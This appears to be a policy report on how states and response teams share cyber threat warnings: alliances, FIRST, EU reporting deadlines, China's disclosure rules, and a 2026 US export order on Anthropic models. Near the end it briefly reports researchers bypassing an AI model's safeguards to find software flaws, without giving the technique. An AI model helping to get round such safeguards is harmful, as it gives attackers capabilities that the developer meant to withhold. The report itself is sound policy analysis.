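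Sharing is harder when a flaw is useful for offensive operations. An agency may be using the flaw to spy on an attacker, or saving it for a war. If it warns 31 allies, someone will probably patch the flaw, and the agency will no longer be able to use it. *Sharing Cyber Capabilities within the Alliance*, from JAPCC, a NATO-accredited centre for air power, points out that others can also copy a cyber weapon or work out how it functions, and describes national cyber forces as still working largely alone. An ally might therefore not warn others about a flaw that an AI agent has just found and begun to exploit.

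Allies also want to keep control of the data they share. When NATO announced in August 2026 that its Maven Smart System had become fully operational, Ellermann-Kingombe spoke of sharing data securely "while respecting national sovereignty" (NATO, 2026). The malware platform already does this fairly well for indicators, but respecting sovereignty usually means that countries don't share victims' names, intercepted messages or chat logs.

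### Wider coalitions

Some groups include many countries outside both alliances. The largest is the Counter Ransomware Initiative, which the White House started with about 30 countries in October 2021 to fight criminals who lock up victims' data and demand payment. It had 68 members by its 2024 meeting. Members have set up two platforms for exchanging indicators, one led by Lithuania and the other by Israel and the United Arab Emirates. They have also backed a statement that governments should not pay ransoms. Cooperation is easier here because few governments will defend a criminal gang, whereas many would hesitate to accuse China or Russia of espionage. But the initiative's focus on ransomware leaves out attackers who steal data for a state, and its membership figures do not show how many warnings members share through the platforms.

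The G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) run several smaller groups. The Cyber Expert Group, set up in 2015, brings together finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. In April 2024 it rehearsed the response to a large cyberattack on the financial systems of all seven countries, and in September 2025 it published a statement on AI and cybersecurity. A separate working group of national cyber agencies has met since 2024. These groups mostly agree on principles and rehearse who should contact whom. A bank that urgently needs a technical detail, such as a server address, would get it from its ISAC or national response team.

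Joint advisories can also include individual countries without creating a new organisation. Germany, Japan and South Korea co-signed the APT40 advisory, and agencies from 13 countries signed the August 2025 advisory on the Chinese espionage group Salt Typhoon. Co-signers read the draft before publication, so they can start searching their own networks early. Each additional co-signer also has to approve the text.

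Some of this exchange can work between states that disagree about almost everything else. *Information Sharing as a Critical Best Practice* argues that sharing technical data avoids the difficulty of first agreeing on norms for cyberspace. Two governments that may never agree on when spying is acceptable can still block the same server, although the argument is weaker if one of them is using that server for its own operations.

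### Do smaller groups share more?

People who defend closed alliances usually say that small groups share more because members deal with each other repeatedly, clear their staff to similar standards and can punish a leak. Simple game theory supports the point about repeated dealings. Take two agencies that each have one useful finding a week:

- If both share, each gains 3.
- If one withholds and the other shares, the one that withholds gains 5, since it learns something and risks nothing. The other gains 0.
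- If neither shares, each gains 1.

In a single exchange, withholding pays better whatever the other agency does. Now suppose they exchange every week, and each will stop sharing for good if the other cheats. Sharing is then worthwhile as long as

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5,

where δ is the weight an agency gives to next week's gains compared with this week's. Agencies that have exchanged intelligence for 70 years presumably give next week's gains nearly full weight. The threat only works, however, if each agency can tell when the other is holding back. A partner's silence might mean that it is hiding something or that it has found nothing.

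The size of an alliance most directly affects the risk of leaks. If each recipient has a 1 per cent chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 4 per cent with four recipients, the number of partners a country has in the Five Eyes, and 27 per cent with 31, the number it has in NATO. It is also harder to find out who leaked the secret among 31 recipients. But many more countries can use a warning shared with the larger group. The added risk is probably too high for the identity of a human source, but it hardly matters for a file hash.

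Experiments give less support to small groups than theory would suggest. In a 1994 study by Isaac, Walker and Williams, students could pay into a shared fund, and groups of 40 and 100 did better than groups of 4 and 10. The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that large groups do worse at providing goods that everyone can use, because each member's contribution makes little difference. The students had no secret sources to protect, so the result applies better to ordinary threat indicators than to intelligence.

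For years, NATO members had agreements on sharing threat intelligence but could not work together in real time, according to Federal News Network's *DoD, NATO turn to collective defense against cyber attacks*. In 2019, only five of the then 29 allies (Belgium, France, the Netherlands, the UK and the US) joined a new network meant to fix this. These five could evidently start sooner than the rest, but the group's small size may not have been the reason, since they were also among the better-equipped allies.

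The Five Eyes alliance's record of punishing members is also mixed. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer, sold Five Eyes intelligence to Russia for more than four years until his arrest in January 2012. In 2013, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. Canada and the US both stayed in the alliance. The US did cut back the intelligence it gave New Zealand in the 1980s, but it did so because New Zealand had banned nuclear-armed ships.

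Testing how well each group shares intelligence would require comparing the number, sensitivity and speed of the warnings its members exchange, but governments keep most of that data secret. Until they publish some of it, the safest conclusion is that small groups are better for sharing material that could expose a source. There is little reason to restrict ordinary indicators to those groups.

### Depending on the United States

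Both alliances are valuable in large part because the US collects more intelligence than its partners, but this also gives smaller members a reason to spend less on their own collection. In 1966, Olson and Richard Zeckhauser described this problem in NATO's defence spending, where the largest member gains so much from the common defence that it will pay for most of it anyway. Crowther says NATO helps allies build their own cyber capability, rather than providing security for them, partly to prevent "free riding in cyberspace". Free riding on warnings does little harm to the sender, because another country can read a warning without using it up. It does more harm to the recipient, because a country without its own analysts cannot check an American warning, add to it or replace it if the warnings stop.

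The US can stop sharing warnings for political reasons. In March 2025, it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. Ukraine is not a NATO member, but allies could see how quickly such a decision takes effect. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington also decides which allies can use the most cyber-capable AI models. An ally could therefore receive a timely warning about a newly found flaw but lack the models others are using to look for more.

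Cuts to American agencies can have a similar effect even if policy towards allies does not change. CISA matters abroad because it is the main civilian outlet for US warnings and deals directly with foreign response teams. James Walkinshaw, a Democratic congressman who opposes the cuts, says it has shrunk from nearly 3,400 employees to roughly 2,200, according to Newsroom America's *Walkinshaw Presses DHS Secretary on CISA Staffing After Nationwide Outages* (2026). In June 2026, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said the agency needs 2,800 employees. In November, he told Congress that it had "not missed a mission", but could not say how many fully onboarded employees it had.

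CISA is trying to rebuild, and about 250 prospective employees were waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them started and nobody left, the agency would have about 2,450 people, still 350 short of Mullin's figure. But the administration's 2027 budget proposed cutting $707 million and 860 positions from the agency (The Next Web, *Trump’s FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security*).

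Staff numbers alone do not show whether foreign partners receive fewer warnings, because the NSA still collects intelligence and automated feeds need few people. The loss of experienced staff may do more damage. According to *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026), those who left include David Stern, the driving force behind CISA's programme for warning organisations that ransomware attackers had got in. CISA had also used the programme to alert victims abroad through their national response teams. In August, Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to find out what the agency had lost and whether anyone had replaced the departed employees' knowledge.

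European allies could reduce their dependence on American intelligence by sharing more among themselves. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) recommends that they coordinate their strategies through NATO's proposed data-sharing framework and existing links with the EU. Although they could not quickly replace American signals intelligence, they could exchange more of what their own hospitals, companies and response teams already see, most of which is not secret.

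## Sharing through networks of national response teams

National response teams are more open than the alliances because they mostly exchange unclassified material. The Portuguese team, for example, can receive a warning from Japan or Brazil without a security clearance or an intelligence agreement. These teams usually know less than an intelligence service about who is behind an attack, but they already work with the hospitals and companies that have to block a malicious address or install a patch.

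### How FIRST works

FIRST, the global association of response teams, is a private non-profit body that was not established by treaty. Teams can join without parliamentary ratification, and members have no legal duty to share information or even to answer a message. Its members include teams from companies and universities as well as national teams.

To join FIRST, a team needs existing members, usually two, to sponsor it. One of them normally visits to check that the team has secure premises, written procedures and someone to answer the phone. FIRST's board then votes on the application. New members get access to a directory of contacts, mailing lists, a shared server for threat records and an annual conference, where many teams first meet.

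Suppose the Portuguese team traces stolen patient lists to a server in Brazil. It looks up the Brazilian team in the directory, sends the address and asks for help taking the server offline. This might take an hour if the two analysts have worked together before. Otherwise, the Brazilian analyst may want evidence first or leave the message until morning.

Personal trust does not scale well. A network of n teams has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 351 for 27 teams and 319,600 for 800, roughly the number of teams affiliated with FIRST. No team can know all the others, so FIRST relies on sponsorship. However, a sponsor's assessment describes a team as it was when it joined. Its experienced staff may have left since, or its government may have moved it into an intelligence agency. FIRST can also suspend members, as it did with Russian and Belarusian teams in 2022.

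### The regional networks

Regional networks are smaller and connect teams that share time zones, languages or donors. The membership figures below are approximate and date from the early 2020s.

- APCERT, for Asia and the Pacific, started in 2003 with 15 teams and grew to about 33, from some two dozen economies. The word "economies" allows teams from both China and Taiwan to belong. Members keep a contact point for urgent cases and hold a yearly drill, which about 25 teams joined in 2022.
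- CSIRTAmericas, run by the Organization of American States, connects several dozen government teams in around 20 countries. Its staff also send alerts to members and organise training.
- OIC-CERT, for members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, dates from 2009 and has its secretariat in Malaysia. It has teams in roughly 27 of the organisation's 57 states.
- AfricaCERT, based in Ghana, has put much of its effort into training and into helping countries set up their first teams.

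Some teams belong to several networks. Malaysia's, for example, is a member of FIRST, APCERT and OIC-CERT, so it could relay a warning from Japan's team to Egypt's if the Traffic Light Protocol label allowed it. A warning can therefore pass through several countries without any government deciding that it should. However, a busy team may not pass it on, and the sender may never find out.

The networks count teams and drills, but these figures are weak evidence of how fast real warnings arrive. Drills start at an agreed time, when the right people are at their desks.

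### The EU's three levels

The EU has turned this kind of cooperation into law. Its members have to maintain response teams and crisis authorities, and the Council of the European Union, where national governments meet, adopted a plan on 6 June 2025 for how they should work together. The Council of the European Union's *EU blueprint for cyber crisis management* (2025) divides the work into three levels:

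| Level | Main body | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | CSIRTs Network | Exchanges technical details of incidents, looks for the cause and suggests ways to limit the damage |
| Operational | EU-CyCLONe | Assesses the consequences, coordinates national crisis authorities and briefs politicians |
| Political | The Council | Decides on the political response, including diplomatic measures |

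ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, provides the secretariat for both networks. CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, belongs to the CSIRTs Network.

The blueprint is a recommendation, so no court can enforce it. It sets three thresholds. A "significant" incident causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable harm to others. A "large-scale" incident exceeds one member state's capacity to respond or has a significant impact on at least two. A "cyber crisis" is a large-scale incident that has grown until it disrupts the EU's internal market or seriously threatens public safety.

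### How a case escalates

Suppose an AI agent shuts down the booking systems of hospitals in Portugal and Spain. Under the blueprint, the case would move up roughly like this:

1. The Portuguese team learns of the incident. The Council says that states "are encouraged to share" such information within the networks.
2. The CSIRTs Network compares evidence and advises EU-CyCLONe on whether the incident may be large-scale.
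3. EU-CyCLONe assesses the impact, proposes measures and briefs the Council. The European Commission, normally an observer there, takes part as a full member if the incident affects or is likely to affect critical services.
4. The Council's rotating presidency can activate the EU's general crisis arrangements, at first only to share information and then in full, with roundtables of governments and EU bodies.

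Each network decides independently whether to activate, so neither can delay the other. However, the technical teams could be working at full capacity before the crisis authorities have met. A country that needs more help can request the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private incident responders that should deploy within 24 hours.

The Portuguese team can send the attacker's server address to the other teams before any of this happens, while everyone else is still deciding whether the incident is large-scale. Escalation brings in more help and political attention, but most cases will never need it. An agent that quietly copies patient lists from one small clinic in each of ten countries might not have a "significant impact" in any of them, but teams in all ten would benefit from the same technical warning.

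The thresholds are also hard to compare between countries, because one government may describe an incident as serious when another would handle it as routine. The Council has asked EU-CyCLONe to agree on a common severity scale by June 2027.

### The reporting clocks

Two EU laws set deadlines for the reports that feed these networks. The NIS2 Directive applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in critical sectors such as health, energy and transport. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026.

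| | NIS2 Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The affected organisation, such as a hospital | The product's manufacturer |
| What it reports | A significant incident | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe incident affecting the product's security |
| Early warning | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Final report | One month after the notification | 14 days after a fix or mitigation becomes available; for a severe incident, one month after the notification |

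As under the AI incident laws, the 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines start to run only when the organisation becomes aware of the event. A NIS2 early warning can be very short. Where applicable, it must indicate whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether other countries might be affected. Indicators of compromise come with the 72-hour notification, and only if they are available.

The laws differ more in how reports reach other countries. Under NIS2, the hospital reports to its own country, whose authorities must inform other affected states "without undue delay", particularly when the incident concerns two or more states. This requires someone to recognise that the incident affects more than one country. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the software company reports through one online platform, and the team that receives the report forwards it to teams in other EU countries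 where the product is available. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) adds that the receiving team can delay forwarding the report in exceptional circumstances, which a separate Commission regulation defines.

#### Whether the platform works

The Single Reporting Platform opened on the day the duties began. *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) describes a rather manual first version. It has no API through which a company's own systems could submit reports automatically, so staff fill in a web form for each event. The company also has to choose the right national team, generally the one in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. If it chooses the wrong one, it may have to submit the report again.

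To allow for emergencies, ENISA lets a company's representative file up to 20 notifications before the national team has finished verifying them. ENISA normally gets its copy of a notification when the receiving team does, although it initially sees only part of the most sensitive reports.

The platform accepts reports, but there appear to be no public figures yet on how many have arrived, how fast teams forward them, or whether it has had outages. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it speeds up warnings.

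The most relevant gap for AI incidents is in voluntary reporting. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, a page from before the launch, said that any person or organisation could report voluntarily through the platform from 11 September. According to Markovic, this will come in a later phase. An AI developer that sees an attacker using its model against somebody else's booking software has no clear duty to report under either law, because it is neither the victim nor the maker of the flawed product. Voluntary reporting through the platform would have suited such a developer, but for now it has to contact a national team directly, and should probably do so without waiting for the platform.

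### One incident, hour by hour

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent breaks into a large Portuguese hospital at 2 a.m. on a Monday through a previously unknown flaw in booking software made by a Spanish company. The hospital and the company both report at their legal deadlines.

| Hours since break-in | Time | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monday, 2 a.m. | The agent gets in |
| 1.2 | Monday, 3:12 a.m. | The agent starts stealing data |
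| 7 | Monday, 9 a.m. | Hospital staff notice, which starts the NIS2 clock |
| 13 | Monday, 3 p.m. | The software company confirms that someone is exploiting the flaw, which starts the Cyber Resilience Act clock |
| 31 | Tuesday, 9 a.m. | The hospital sends its early warning to the Portuguese team |
| 37 | Tuesday, 3 p.m. | The company sends its early warning to the Spanish team, which forwards it to other countries' teams |
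| 55 | Wednesday, 9 a.m. | The Portuguese team should have given the hospital its first feedback, if possible |
| 79 | Thursday, 9 a.m. | The hospital sends its fuller notification, with any indicators it has |
| 85 | Thursday, 3 p.m. | The company sends its fuller notification, with what it knows about the flaw and possible countermeasures |

The theft starts after 72 minutes, the median for the fastest intrusions mentioned earlier. A Polish hospital with the same software is safe only if the agent does not attack it before the warning arrives. The Polish team would hear about the flaw on Tuesday afternoon, about a day and a half after the break-in, and might wait until Thursday for details it could use. Neither law then gives the team a fixed number of hours to warn Polish hospitals.

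If the company issued a patch the following Monday, its final report would be due two weeks later. The Portuguese hospital's final report would be due a month after its Thursday notification. These reports can help analysts understand the attack but would arrive too late to stop it.

The deadlines are upper limits, and a good team would act well before them. The Portuguese hospital could phone its national team at 9:30 on Monday, and the team could send the server address to its counterparts before lunch. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires the software company to inform affected users, but sets no deadline in hours. If the company emailed all its customers on Monday evening, the warning would reach the Polish hospital sooner than through the official route in the table. Hospitals that use different software but face the same attacker would not get that email, so they would still need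 the server address from their response teams.

### ENISA's warning about capacity

These deadlines also create work for the people who receive the reports. In a July paper on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, ENISA (2026) warned that wider reporting duties would sharply increase the number of reports just as AI accelerated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Simultaneous surges could exceed what national authorities can handle. The agency recommended that governments plan for surge capacity and rehearse several incidents at once, and said that its own capacity might need reinforcement too. It left open how a team should choose between incidents that all meet the legal threshold.

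The paper reports that an unnamed company had about 80 CVEs, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 in the first quarter of 2026. When the company started using AI tools, the number rose to about 500 a day. At that rate, it would have 45,000 in a 90-day quarter, about 560 times as many as in early 2025.

This is one company's account, and the paper does not say how long the surge lasted. It could reflect a backlog of old flaws that the tools found all at once. The Cyber Resilience Act requires companies to report a flaw only if attackers are already exploiting it, so the company would not have to report most of these. If attackers were exploiting 1 per cent of them, the company would have to file five reports a day through the web form. One company could manage that, but hundreds of companies filing at that rate might overwhelm the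 teams.

Some projects have already had trouble keeping up. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, closed their programme for receiving vulnerability reports in January 2026 because they could not cope with the volume and poor quality of submissions. ENISA says the quality of AI-written reports has since risen considerably. Better reports are easier to trust, but reviewers still have to read them, and more of them now describe real problems that need fixing.

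ENISA also describes an "Authority Gap". In many organisations, a board has to approve changes to important systems, but it cannot meet in the few minutes an automated attack may leave. The agency thinks some critical service providers may have to let software install patches without approval, although a faulty patch could shut down a hospital's systems. The gap concerns fixes rather than warnings, but a response team whose managers approve every outgoing alert would face a similar problem. It could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance which indicators its analysts may send without approval.

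The paper's version history gives some idea of how quickly the networks usually work. ENISA had a draft on 4 May and shared it with the CSIRTs Network and EU-CyCLONe four days later. Incorporating their comments took until 11 June, and the paper was published in July. Two months is reasonable for general advice, but the same rounds of consultation would be too slow to be useful for sharing a server address.

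Faster warnings would also not help organisations that are slow to act on them. *EU cyber scores look healthy* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 45 per cent of IT service management providers surveyed for ENISA's November 2026 assessment of cybersecurity in the EU had taken more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems. These companies run systems for others, so the Polish hospital could be warned quickly and still remain exposed for months because its supplier is slow.

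### What the Commission has asked for

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, presented on 7 July 2026, calls for "structured information sharing" on AI-driven threats through existing EU networks. Its only statement on intelligence from AI developers is that ENISA "should explore ways to assist cooperation with AI providers". This task has no deadline, budget or expected result and is not among the plan's nine key actions.

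The Commission was more specific about access to AI models, promising guidance by the end of 2026 on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The guidance should help organisations that have access share what they learn, and encourage developers to tell them early about planned access programmes. The Commission also wants ENISA and its own research centre to set up a secure platform for testing such models. Like OpenAI's Trusted Access programme, these measures would help defenders without requiring developers to report misuse.

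ENISA cannot compel AI developers to hand over threat intelligence, and a voluntary arrangement would need rules on privacy, confidentiality and what the AI Office may do with the information. These are reasons to start cautiously, but ENISA could take a modest first step before all the rules are settled. It could publish a contact point staffed at night and a one-page form for a short technical record.

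It is unclear whether ENISA has opened talks with developers since July. The most visible step was the September launch of the reporting platform, which did not include the voluntary reporting that developers could have used. A separate proposal from January 2026 might eventually give the agency a stronger role. According to *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* (2026) by EuRepoC, a European research group that tracks cyber incidents, the draft would make ENISA an active participant in both networks. ENISA would also build shared stores of threat intelligence with bodies such as Europol, the EU's police agency. These stores would be a natural place for any findings that developers supplied.

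### What Cyber Europe 2026 tested

The EU rehearsed the blueprint on 10 and 11 June 2026 in Cyber Europe, an exercise that ENISA organises. More than 5,000 people took part. The exercise was the blueprint's first EU-wide test, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026).

In the scenario, attackers hit ports and railways across Europe at the same time. Cargo and cross-border trains stopped moving, and ships nearly collided. Ransomware paralysed ticketing services, and activists used leaked passenger data to spread disinformation. Players had to analyse the attacks, share information with the right people and coordinate at all three levels. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2026* (2026) explains that they also practised calling on the Cybersecurity Reserve, for the first time in a Cyber Europe exercise.

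ENISA left the findings to later after-action reports, none of which appears to be public yet. Its announcement does not give the time warnings took to move between countries, so it is impossible to say whether the blueprint passed the test. The announcement also does not mention AI-driven attacks. They would have been worth including because an attacker that moves from one port to the next within minutes puts more pressure on sharing than one that strikes all the ports at once.

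An exercise like this is good at exposing outdated phone numbers and confusion over who should call whom. It is a weaker test of whether governments will share information when disclosure could harm them, because a minister loses nothing by admitting that attackers have broken into a railway in a simulation.

### Do states hold back incidents?

Critics of these networks say that states keep their most important incidents to themselves. States have an incentive to do so. A government that has just lost data gains little by telling 26 others, since the attacker has already hit it. Disclosure could also embarrass a minister, disrupt a police investigation or reveal that an intelligence service is watching the attacker. NIS2 also allows states to withhold information if disclosing it would harm their essential security interests.

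The EU's Court of Auditors gave the critics some support in September 2026, when its report on the EU's €1.4 billion of cybersecurity spending named "the insufficient exchange of information" as a central weakness (Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*). National security laws restricted what states could share. ENISA's November assessment also found remaining gaps in coordination and crisis management (Magenta, 2026, *ENISA*).

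However, many of the problems the auditors found would slow down even governments that wanted to share. Nobody had formally defined how the response teams and EU-CyCLONe should divide their roles. Many states had been slow to write NIS2 into national law. Procurement delays had kept two of the cross-border hubs in the EU's planned alert system from starting work, and the system still lacked cooperation agreements, technical standards and a common classification scheme. The auditors also found that the EU was not vetting organisations that received its cybersecurity funding, which could let sensitive information reach governments outside the EU and would have given states a good reason to hold some information back.

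Another reply is that teams also share information outside the networks' formal channels. Two analysts who trust each other may settle a case by phone, and the Council expects teams to exchange information bilaterally as well as through the CSIRTs Network. Bilateral exchange works well for the two countries involved, but other countries do not benefit from it.

ENISA's annual threat review gives a rough idea of how much detail reaches the EU level. The 2026 edition analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, but the agency could identify how intruders got in for only about 5 per cent of cases, according to Muncaster. About half of the incidents were low-impact attacks that flooded websites with traffic and involved no break-in, and many victims of break-ins never find out how the intruder entered. Withholding may also be part of the explanation.

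The Cyber Resilience Act may reduce the problem for product flaws, because forwarding is now the default and a team needs a reason to delay it. The Act doesn't help in an espionage case where a foreign ministry discovers stolen passwords but no new flaw. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that the EU should adopt something like CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing, which would speed up delivery of whatever governments agree to send.

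The evidence therefore shows that EU states share too little, but not how much of this is deliberate. Withholding is probably more common when an incident involves a state's own ministries or intelligence operations than when criminals attack a clinic. ENISA could test this by comparing the number of significant incidents reported to each state under NIS2 with the number that state shares through the CSIRTs Network, and publishing the totals without naming victims. States already have to send ENISA anonymised summaries of their incidents every three months, so the first of these counts should already exist.

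## Warning states outside the alliances

Of the UN's 193 member states, 155 are not in the Five Eyes, NATO or the EU. A few, such as Japan and South Korea, work closely with the alliances and co-sign some of their advisories. Most of the others are rivals (above all China and Russia), non-aligned states with capable response teams (such as India and Brazil), or states with little capacity to use a warning. Clinics in all these groups of states may use the same booking software, so an AI agent that breaks into clinics through it in one country could do the same in others.

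### What each group receives today

Rivals can read whatever the alliances publish. In April 2022, the Five Eyes cyber agencies issued a joint advisory on Russian hacking groups. *Russian State-Sponsored and Criminal Cyber Threat* (2022), from New Zealand's NCSC, is labelled TLP:WHITE (now called TLP:CLEAR), so anyone could read it, including the groups it describes. Agencies use this label when they see little or no risk of misuse, so they have already removed anything a rival could exploit. China also has direct contacts through APCERT, the Asia-Pacific network of response teams, to which its national team belongs alongside teams from Japan and Australia.

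India and Brazil get most of the unclassified technical material. Their national incident response teams belong to FIRST and to regional networks, and both countries have joined the Counter Ransomware Initiative. But neither sees the alliances' classified reports, and they usually see joint advisories only when they are published. Since 2022, India's team has required organisations to report incidents within six hours, compared with 24 in the EU.

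The remaining states can read the same public advisories, but may have nobody to act on them. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, counted 139 countries out of 194 with an active national response team in 2024. Shadowserver, a non-profit that scans the internet, sends free daily lists of infected and exposed machines to about 200 national teams. A country without a team can't easily use these lists, because someone has to find each machine's owner and persuade them to fix it. Clinics there are more likely to get protection from a commercial antivirus product that updates itself.

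### Suspension from FIRST

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 quickly affected the response teams. Four days later, TF-CSIRT, an association of mainly European teams, suspended RU-CERT's accreditation, according to the entry *RU-CERT* in TF-CSIRT's public directory. RU-CERT handles incidents for Russian internet users generally and had belonged to FIRST since August 2002.

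FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members in March. CovertAction Magazine, which is strongly critical of US foreign policy, lists teams from the Bank of Russia, the security company Kaspersky and a subsidiary of the bank Sberbank among the suspended members. FIRST had also suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019, after the US put export controls on it. Most of FIRST's members are outside the US, but American law can limit whom it deals with because it is registered there.

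A suspended team loses access to FIRST's contacts and shared data. It can still read public warnings, and a former contact can phone it if sanctions law allows. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Kaspersky’s statement on the FIRST membership suspension* (2022) objected that the suspension damaged the whole profession by calling trust between experts into question.

Eugene Kaspersky made a more concrete argument that spring, after Germany's cybersecurity agency warned against using his company's antivirus software. He wrote in *Open Letter* that German equipment makers would stop hearing from the company about critical flaws in their products, and that European responders would lose threat data from Russia. Kaspersky had an obvious commercial interest in this argument, and his company could have kept emailing manufacturers about flaws despite the warning. The data from Russian networks would have been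 harder to replace, since few Western companies still had sensors there.

FIRST's members also had reasons to be cautious. A Russian team may want to protect ordinary users but still have to give the state what it learns. During a war, a list of vulnerable Ukrainian or Polish machines would be valuable to Russian military hackers. There appear to be no public figures on how many warnings the suspension stopped in either direction.

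### China's two-day rule

China's rules on vulnerabilities have also led others to withhold information. Three Chinese authorities issued the rules in July 2021, effective 1 September. Under Article 7, a company that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it within two days to a platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, even if it has no patch.

Article 9 bars people in China from disclosing an unpublished flaw to any organisation or person abroad other than the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai who finds a flaw in Spanish booking software may therefore tell the Spanish company but not the Portuguese response team.

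The stated purpose is to get flaws fixed and stop people from publicising them recklessly. Foreign governments worry that Chinese intelligence will use the flaws before they are fixed. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how reports pass from the ministry's platform to other bodies, including some with links to the Ministry of State Security. The intelligence service can therefore probably see the reports, but the research does not show how often it has used one in an attack. The authorities have taken the reporting duty seriously. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud after one of the company's engineers found the Log4Shell flaw in 2021 and the company failed to report it to the ministry promptly.

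The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a somewhat similar duty, but only for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. China's rule also covers flaws that no attacker has found yet, which are the most useful for espionage.

### The SharePoint attacks and Microsoft's tiers

Microsoft's Active Protections Program gives selected security companies advance details of flaws so their products can block attacks as soon as the flaws become public. About a dozen Chinese companies belonged to it in 2025, according to Windows Central.

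In May that year, a Vietnamese researcher demonstrated a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Partners received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Attackers started exploiting SharePoint servers on 7 July. Microsoft's first patch, released the next day, did not fully fix the flaw. The attackers targeted as many as 400 organisations, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*.

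Microsoft and Google linked the first attacks to groups in China, and several experts suspected a partner had leaked the details, as Reuters' *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* reported. Microsoft had already expelled a partner in Hangzhou after a leak in 2012, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*.

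The timing suggests a leak but does not prove one. The researcher had shown the flaw seven weeks before the attacks, and someone else could have found it independently. That August, ProPublica reported that Microsoft was also using engineers in China to maintain SharePoint. Beijing denied involvement, and Microsoft does not appear to have published the result of its investigation.

Microsoft restricted access anyway. The new limits apply to partners in "countries where they’re required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as a spokesperson put it in Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). These partners no longer get proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates how to exploit a flaw. Microsoft now sorts its partners into tiers:

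| Tier | Notice before the monthly patches | Open to partners under mandatory disclosure laws? |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Yes, without proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | No |
| Advance Notification Service | 5 days | No |
| Validate | By invitation, to test Microsoft's guidance | No |

Six hours is well short of China's two-day deadline, so the patch would normally be out before a Chinese partner had to report anything. Read literally, Article 7 might not apply, because the partner did not make the flawed product. But other Chinese laws require companies to help the intelligence services, and Microsoft evidently did not want to rely on a narrow reading of Article 7.

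National response teams do not get early notice through Microsoft's tiers either. Under a separate arrangement, Microsoft gives them a feed of malicious web addresses and a list of its own legitimate files, which helps them avoid false alarms. Teams in Ghana and Portugal are therefore both worse placed than a large antivirus company in California.

### The US order of June 2026

Allies found out in 2026 that they could be shut out too. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, its access programme for defenders. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards against cyber misuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) give the main dates:

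- 12 June: the US Commerce Department requires a licence before any foreign person can use either model. This includes allies' citizens, foreigners living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic cannot check users' nationality in real time, so it turns both models off for everyone.
- 26 June: the department exempts certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Some US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure get it back.
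- 30 June: the department lifts the controls on both models.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns worldwide. Anthropic is still working with the government on restoring Mythos 5 to other partners, including those abroad.

The department acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

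The order was a private letter to one company. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers but had never used one so broadly. One of the letter's legal grounds concerned military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to Mayer Brown, although the letter applied to every foreigner. The department had previously told companies that remote use of software was not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

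In return for the department lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the US government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

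### ENISA's wait for Mythos

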